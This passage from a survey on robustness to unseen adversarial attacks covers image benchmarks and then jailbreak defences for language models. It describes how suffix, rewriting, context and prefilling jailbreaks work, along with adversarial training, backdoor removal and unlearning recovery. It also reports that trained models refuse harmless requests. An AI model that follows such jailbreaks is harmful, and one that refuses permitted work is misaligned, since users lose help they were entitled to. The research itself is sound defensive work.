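1. The environment fixes the set K of attacks that can occur, the set of attacks that the trainer knows about, and a threshold γ.
2. The trainer produces a network using only the known attacks.
3. The trainer wins if the network's error over K is at most γ times the lowest error that any available network could reach.

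For example, if the best possible error is 40% and γ is 1.25, the network may have an error of up to 50%. The error can be averaged over K, measured on the worst attack, or reported separately for each attack.

Nobody knows the lowest possible error, so the benchmark estimates it. For each attack, Dai and colleagues train three ResNet-18s on that attack and average their accuracies. The competitiveness ratio of a network under an attack P is then

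CR(P) = 100 × (network's accuracy under P) / (specialists' accuracy under P).

The average ratio is the mean of CR(P) over all attacks, and the worst-case ratio is the lowest CR(P). Both can exceed 100 in principle, because a large network could beat a ResNet-18 specialist.

Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks on clean images and 180 attacks, covering nine attack types at 20 sizes each. The types are L∞, L2 and L1 changes, StAdv, ReColorAdv, elastic warps, two attacks on the JPEG-compressed image, and an LPIPS-bounded attack. The benchmark's rules exclude defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, including diffusion purifiers.

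A mean of ratios gives the sizes at which even specialists do badly as much weight as the easy ones, whereas the ratio of sums in UAR gives them less. The invented defence in the earlier table has a UAR of 50 for both JPEG and fog, but its six ratios average 36.8 for JPEG and 46.9 for fog. Its worst-case ratio is 0, because it fails on every image at the largest JPEG size, where the specialists reach 1.1% accuracy. An error-based score, as in the game, would barely reflect that difference, since the errors are 100% and 98.9%.

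The two leaderboards had different leaders when Dai and colleagues published them in 2023. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Rank | Average ratio | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meta noise generator with extra data: 67.76 (88.9%) | PAT with variation regularization: 3.30 (72.5%) |
| 2 | L2 training with a million synthetic images: 65.44 (91.8%) | PAT: 3.04 (71.6%) |
| 3 | Meta noise generator: 63.54 (81.5%) | Manifold regularization: 2.47 (72.1%) |

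Dai and colleagues conclude that defences have improved in average robustness, but that all 16 networks do worse than random guessing in the worst case. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 images under any attack. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so the ratio of the classifier's accuracy to a specialist's is at least 10%. This classifier would therefore top the worst-case leaderboard by a wide margin.

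The worst-case result is less alarming than it sounds because many of the 180 attacks are very large. The L∞ radius goes up to 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 radius up to 2.5, five times the usual 0.5. PAT, which has a worst-case ratio of 3.04, still had 27.8% union accuracy against four moderate-sized attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' test. A single low ratio at an extreme size is enough to give a network a low worst-case score. The leaderboard shows that every network has at least one such weakness, but not whether an attacker limited to barely visible changes could find it.

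Spatial attacks were the hardest. The best ratio that any of the 16 networks reached, averaged over each attack's 20 sizes, was 38.48 for elastic warps and 50.35 for StAdv. When Dai and colleagues trained networks with PAT for longer, the average ratio generally rose but the worst-case ratio fell, and elastic warps alone caused the drop. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average ratio of a PAT-trained ResNet-18 to 69.14, higher than any network on the leaderboard, though with a slightly weaker evaluation. The worst-case ratio stayed about the same. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which Dai and colleagues attribute to larger networks overfitting to the attacks they trained on.

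The benchmark includes some attacks that networks saw in training. For the meta noise generator, 16 of the 181 test conditions (8.8%) count as seen because they fall within its training radii, but that count excludes larger attacks of the same types. L∞, L2 and L1 attacks of all sizes make up 60 of the 180 attacks, so a third of its average comes from familiar types. For the L2-trained network in second place, the share is a ninth. A fair test of robustness to unseen attacks would leave out the attack types each network trained on, as Laidlaw and colleagues' unseen mean accuracy does.

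Another limitation is the strength of some attacks. The norm-bounded attacks come from AutoAttack, but StAdv and ReColorAdv run for only 20 steps. In Dai and colleagues' work on variation regularization, short ReColorAdv attacks made a network look much more robust than it was.

MultiRobustBench also reports a stability constant, meant to show whether accuracy drops sharply just outside the trainer's perturbation set. The benchmark pairs attacks the trainer knew with attacks from the full list, keeping only pairs whose specialists' errors differ by at most three points. For each pair, it divides the difference in the network's accuracy by the difference in the specialists' errors, and the constant is the largest result. The constant is erratic because two attacks of almost equal difficulty give a tiny denominator. Among the leading networks, it ranges from 1.75 to 5,823. The lowest value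 belongs to manifold regularization, which trains on no attacks, so there are few pairs to compare.

### Curves in place of a single radius

RobustBench, the leaderboard that most papers report, ranks networks separately for L∞ attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions. A network's rank on the L∞ board depends on its accuracy at one radius, so weakness under L1 attacks doesn't lower an L∞-trained network's rank. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that available benchmarks don't cover sparse perturbations, the kind that L1 attacks produce.

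One proposal is to measure accuracy at every radius. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, so running it once per image gives the whole curve of accuracy against radius. The "attack frontier" is the curve obtained by taking, for each image, the smallest change found by any attack in a large pool, and it is the lowest curve the pool can produce.

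Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and two attacks find errors at these distances.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The frontier reaches zero accuracy at a radius of 1.0. Up to that radius, the area under the frontier is 0.65, and the areas under the curves of attacks A and B are 0.75 and 0.70. The attack optimality index is the area an attack removes divided by the area the frontier removes, which gives 0.25/0.35 = 0.71 for A and 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 for B. Running both attacks gives an index of 1, which means only that nothing else in the pool does better. An attack outside the pool could still find smaller changes.

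Running the full pool on every network would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller ensembles. They start with no attacks and repeatedly either add one or give one already chosen more steps, whichever raises the index most per extra query (a forward or backward pass). On 13 defences not used to choose the ensembles, the L2 ensemble with 4,000 queries came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. The L1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on eight defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. The L∞ ensemble matched or beat it on ten of 13.

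Changing the radius also changed AutoAttack's rankings. Away from RobustBench's standard radius, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under L∞. A leaderboard position therefore depends on a radius that attackers need not use. Scionis and colleagues instead rank defences by the gap between a network's curve and the "defence frontier", the highest accuracy that any network in the comparison reaches at each radius. This is the same idea as the competitiveness ratio, but it compares each network with the best competitor instead of a specialist. This avoids choosing a single radius, though the result still depends on which networks are compared and on the largest radius.

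These ensembles cover L0, L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, so for most defences they hold out only a different attack size or a different norm. The same kind of minimum-size search also works for attacks not defined by a norm. MultiRobustBench uses binary search to find the smallest size at which each attack, including warps and colour changes, succeeds on each image.

### When held-out attacks become familiar

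A held-out attack stops being unseen once researchers start to use it. *advex uar*, the code release for the first version of Kang, Sun and colleagues' benchmark, includes all ten attacks, their calibrated sizes and ResNet-50s trained on each attack. Others need these to reproduce the scores, but developers can also use them to train models on the attacks meant for testing.

Some researchers have since openly trained on the benchmark's attacks. The 18 semantic attacks that Wang and colleagues used for training in 2026 come mostly from the enlarged ImageNet-UA. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues likewise fine-tuned networks on kaleidoscope patterns in their work on successive attacks. This was appropriate because both groups were studying robustness to known attacks, but networks trained this way can't have a meaningful UA2 score.

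Indirect use of the held-out attacks is harder to detect. A developer can follow the rules by training only on L2 attacks, but still try ten versions of a regularizer and publish the one with the best UA2. PAT's LPIPS limit, which depended on the sizes of the test attacks, shows how much such tuning can matter. ImageNet-UA includes 11 extra attacks for this kind of tuning, but developers don't have to use them, and some are similar to core attacks. For example, whirlpools and elastic warps both displace pixels, so tuning a defence on one indirectly uses information about the other.

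An organiser could avoid most of this by keeping some attacks private and running them on submitted networks, but other researchers could not then check whether those attacks were strong enough or whether the attacked images still showed the right object. The DINOv2 result was found only because the L∞ attack was a standard one with a stronger alternative. Few of the newer attacks have a stronger alternative.

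## Language models: robustness to attack types left out of training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Developers can train against known jailbreaks, but attackers can write kinds that training left out. The problem is similar to the one for image classifiers, but the perturbation set and the attacker's goal are different for text.

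### No ball around a prompt

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes how attacks on language models differ from attacks on image classifiers. A jailbreaker can submit any text, not just small changes that preserve a label, and wants one particular kind of output rather than any wrong answer. A prompt ten times as long as the original can still make the same request, so no radius separates allowed changes from forbidden ones. Adversarial training for language models therefore restricts what the model will say, whereas adversarial training for image classifiers smooths the model's response to small changes in the input.

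Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't move a token slightly in the direction of the gradient, as PGD does with a colour value. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, too many to try them all. The main families of attack handle this in different ways.

- Suffix attacks add a string of tokens, often meaningless, to the request. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to guide a search over tokens.
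- Rewriting attacks rephrase the request. PAIR uses a second language model for this, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm.
- Context attacks fill the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies.
- Prefilling attacks supply the beginning of the model's reply.

Robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils according to a judge, often another language model. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%, so the rate means little without a count of how often the model refuses harmless requests. These refusals are the counterpart of lost clean accuracy in image models.

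### R2D2: training on one suffix attack

GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion weights, which is far too slow to repeat for every training example. Mazeika and colleagues' Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) reuses old prompts instead.

1. Keep a pool of 180 adversarial prompts.
2. For each update, pick eight of them and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
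3. Update the weights to make the harmful reply less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2, which adversarially trains a model against GCG, to Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every attack in the benchmark relative to Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no adversarial training. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may need to include several diverse attacks.

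### Short suffixes in training, long ones at test

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M. Their proof concerns a much simpler model, a transformer with one linear attention layer that predicts a number from N worked examples in its prompt. The attacker appends M further examples and shifts each by a limited L2 length. If d is the dimension of each example, the trained model's error under attack is at most

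O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴).

The last term depends on the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so it stays the same size if the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long and the training suffix becomes twice as long.

The bound is very loose. In the full theorem, it is never below 2Tr(Λ), where Λ is the covariance matrix of the examples. A model that always predicts zero has an error of ½Tr(Λ), a quarter of that minimum, so the bound can't show that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt.

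Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens generated by GCG, then attacked them with GCG suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the attack's success rate by at least 30% at every test length. For each model, the success rate also had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test / M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training. This doesn't show that the square root is the right form, because other ratios that rise with test length and fall with training length would probably correlate too.

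Two attacks that don't use suffixes gave opposite results. The table shows their success rates, in per cent, on 100 requests.

| Attack and model | No adversarial training | Suffix length 5 | Length 20 | Length 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 42 | 55 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

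Training on suffixes stopped DeepInception completely, but PAIR still succeeded on about half of the requests to Vicuna. Longer training suffixes didn't help against PAIR, so the short-to-long rule applies to longer suffix attacks but not to other kinds of attack.

### Perturbing the token vectors

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. These numbers can change continuously, so PGD works on them. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) shift the embedding of every token in a harmful request, within an L2 limit, in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely, and train the model to refuse the perturbed request. Their first method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations, as R2D2 does. Their second, CAPO, doesn't need them because its loss compares the model with its original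 version, which discourages it from drifting too far.

Neither method trains on adversarial text, so every text attack in their tests is unseen. The table shows attack success rates (%) on 40 harmful requests and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model and training | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
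| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 99 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 85 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |

(The paper's results table labels the third model CAPO, but the rest of the paper describes it as CAT.) On Zephyr, training on perturbed embeddings protected against PAIR much better than training on GCG did. The same method barely helped Mistral against PAIR and didn't help Phi-3 at all, while CAPO reduced Phi-3's attack success rate from 40% to zero. Transfer therefore depends on the model and the loss function as well as the perturbation set. The test used 40 requests, so each request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points and only the large differences are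 reliable.

CAPO's perturbations are necessary for its robustness to GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO's loss but without perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points on each of two models, falling on one and rising on the other. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between loss under embedding attacks and loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed it from only four models.

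Embedding attacks take much less compute than GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million forward and backward passes for R2D2 and 553,000 for CAPO, a ratio of 299. They took R2D2's settings from its published code, but the shorter run in Mazeika and colleagues' paper works out to about ten million passes, which would make the ratio about 19.

### Needless refusals

The model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, which had the same imperative form as the harmful ones in its training data. It had evidently learned to react partly to grammar, since it refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". The polite form also got it to answer at least one harmful request that it otherwise refused.

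Ordinary benchmarks can miss refusals of harmless questions. Developers often run multiple-choice tests without the chat format used for users' messages, and R2D2's refusals appear mainly in that format. In the chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 multiple-choice questions. The CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, although it had answered nearly all of the 40 harmless requests, so a small set of harmless prompts can make a model look more helpful than it is.

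### Perturbing the hidden layers

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations of a hidden layer. They argue that only one particular input out of an enormous number may trigger a failure, but that hidden layers represent concepts in a more compressed form, so a perturbation there can trigger the failure directly. Some of the perturbed activations correspond to no real input, a relaxation that Kireev and colleagues' RLAT also makes for images.

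In text, the early evidence for this argument was thin. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to detect descriptions of injuries and tested it on adversarial passages written by people, but they did not test jailbreaks. Perturbing a hidden layer instead of the embeddings improved the area under the curve of clean against robust performance by only about 1%. On ImageNet, the improvement was 68% over 18 held-out attacks from the enlarged ImageNet-UA. Most of their ordinary adversarial training runs left the image network less robust to those attacks than before.

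In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an attacker that pushes the model towards a specific harmful reply. It perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers spaced through the network, each within its own L2 limit. Casper and colleagues' attacker only raised the loss. The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. Refusal training uses the same pairs of harmful and harmless replies without perturbations.

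| Test | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (suffix) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Context examples with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

Training used none of these attacks. Refusal training accounts for most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it made the model slightly more vulnerable and the perturbations reversed that effect. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their automatic judge sometimes counts failed attacks as successes, so the true attack success rates may be lower. They still found prompts by hand that worked.

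Backdoors are a harsher test of robustness to unseen inputs. A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret phrase appears in the prompt, and the defender doesn't know the phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five backdoors and scored the replies with a reward model that gives harmless replies higher scores. For one backdoor, the score with the phrase present was −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after preference training with hidden-layer perturbations. Casper and colleagues had mixed results on backdoors, and some of their training runs made a backdoor harder to remove.

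### Newer work

Later methods mix the two approaches. *MixAT* (2025) trains on embedding perturbations and some attacks on the text itself, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its running time stays close to that of CAT and CAPO. The combination follows from the 2024 results, in which PAIR was often the attack that still worked after training on embeddings or suffixes alone.

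*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for why adversarial training on embeddings helps against text attacks. Like Fu and colleagues, it studies linear transformers. It proves a bound on error under input attacks, and this bound falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. It then adds a regularizer based on this theory and tests it on six models against six jailbreak attacks. The computation needed to generate adversarial prompts still drives the field towards continuous perturbations, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives it as the reason for attacking embeddings or hidden layers instead.

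### What model size does to transfer

Size alone doesn't seem to make a model harder to jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues studied six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They found no link between size and robustness within families, but large differences between families, which they attribute to training data and methods.

An adversarially trained model's robustness to a new attack depends on how far that attack is from the one used in training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) trained models of many sizes on GCG with 64 search steps and tested them with 128. Robustness carried over at every size and improved at a similar rate. When training used random tokens instead, small models gained more robustness to GCG than large ones. The paper suggests that small models detect attacks by simple cues, so seeing strange suffixes is enough to help them, while large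 models need to train on more sophisticated attacks. If this pattern holds for other weak attacks, the robustness gained by training on them will transfer less well to stronger attacks as models grow.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights, and Xhonneux and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion, so neither result shows how well their methods work on much larger models.

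### Which explanations carry over from images

Robustness again transfers best between similar attacks. Training against GCG protects well against other suffix attacks but poorly against PAIR, much as L∞ training in image models transfers better to L2 than to L1. Shortcuts are also a problem for both image and language models, since a model can resist the training attack by reacting to a surface feature, such as a threshold in pixel values or an imperative verb.

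The geometric explanations don't apply to language models. An LPIPS ball can help against warps partly because it contains many of them, but the embedding ball contains almost no text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues give radii of 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding (an appendix lists 30% for two models). If two tokens have embeddings of average length in unrelated directions, the distance between them is about 140% of that length, so swapping even one token moves the input outside the ball. A suffix adds tokens, which the ball doesn't allow. Dai and colleagues' bound on unseen attacks doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the attacker's set contains the training set. More likely, different attacks push the model towards the same harmful reply, and training makes that reply less likely whichever attack is used.

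Tramèr and Boneh's proof that robustness to one attack type can conflict with robustness to another requires attacks that give the same input opposite correct answers. For a harmful request to a language model, refusal is correct under every attack, so a model can resist all of them by refusing everything. Robustness instead conflicts with answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process.

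### Attacks that the tests left out

Xhonneux, Sheshadri, Fu and their respective colleagues did not test attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, or requests in another language or an encoded format. Casper and colleagues list rare languages, encodings and ASCII art among known kinds of jailbreak, so these are realistic gaps. The nearest evidence on language comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. Its score on Spanish questions about the books fell from 0.683 to 0.038 with ordinary unlearning and to 0.012 with hidden-layer perturbations. This suggests that the effect can carry over to other languages, but forgetting a topic is a different task from refusing a request.

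The other gap is in testing against adaptive attackers. Xhonneux and colleagues ran an existing attack that its designers call adaptive. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3 and on none against the CAT and CAPO versions. But they used the attack's published commands, whereas an attacker who knew about the training would redesign the attack for that defence.

They also attacked the embeddings with perturbations of unlimited size, and every model, trained or not, then gave the harmful replies. This is a useful check against gradient masking because it shows that the attack's gradients work. It also shows that the training did not remove the model's ability to produce the replies, which an attacker who has the weights can exploit without crafting a prompt. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on unlearning dangerous biology and cyber knowledge, repeated training on two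 examples recovered 74.7% of the lost test performance on average, and 59.9% when the unlearning had used hidden-layer perturbations.
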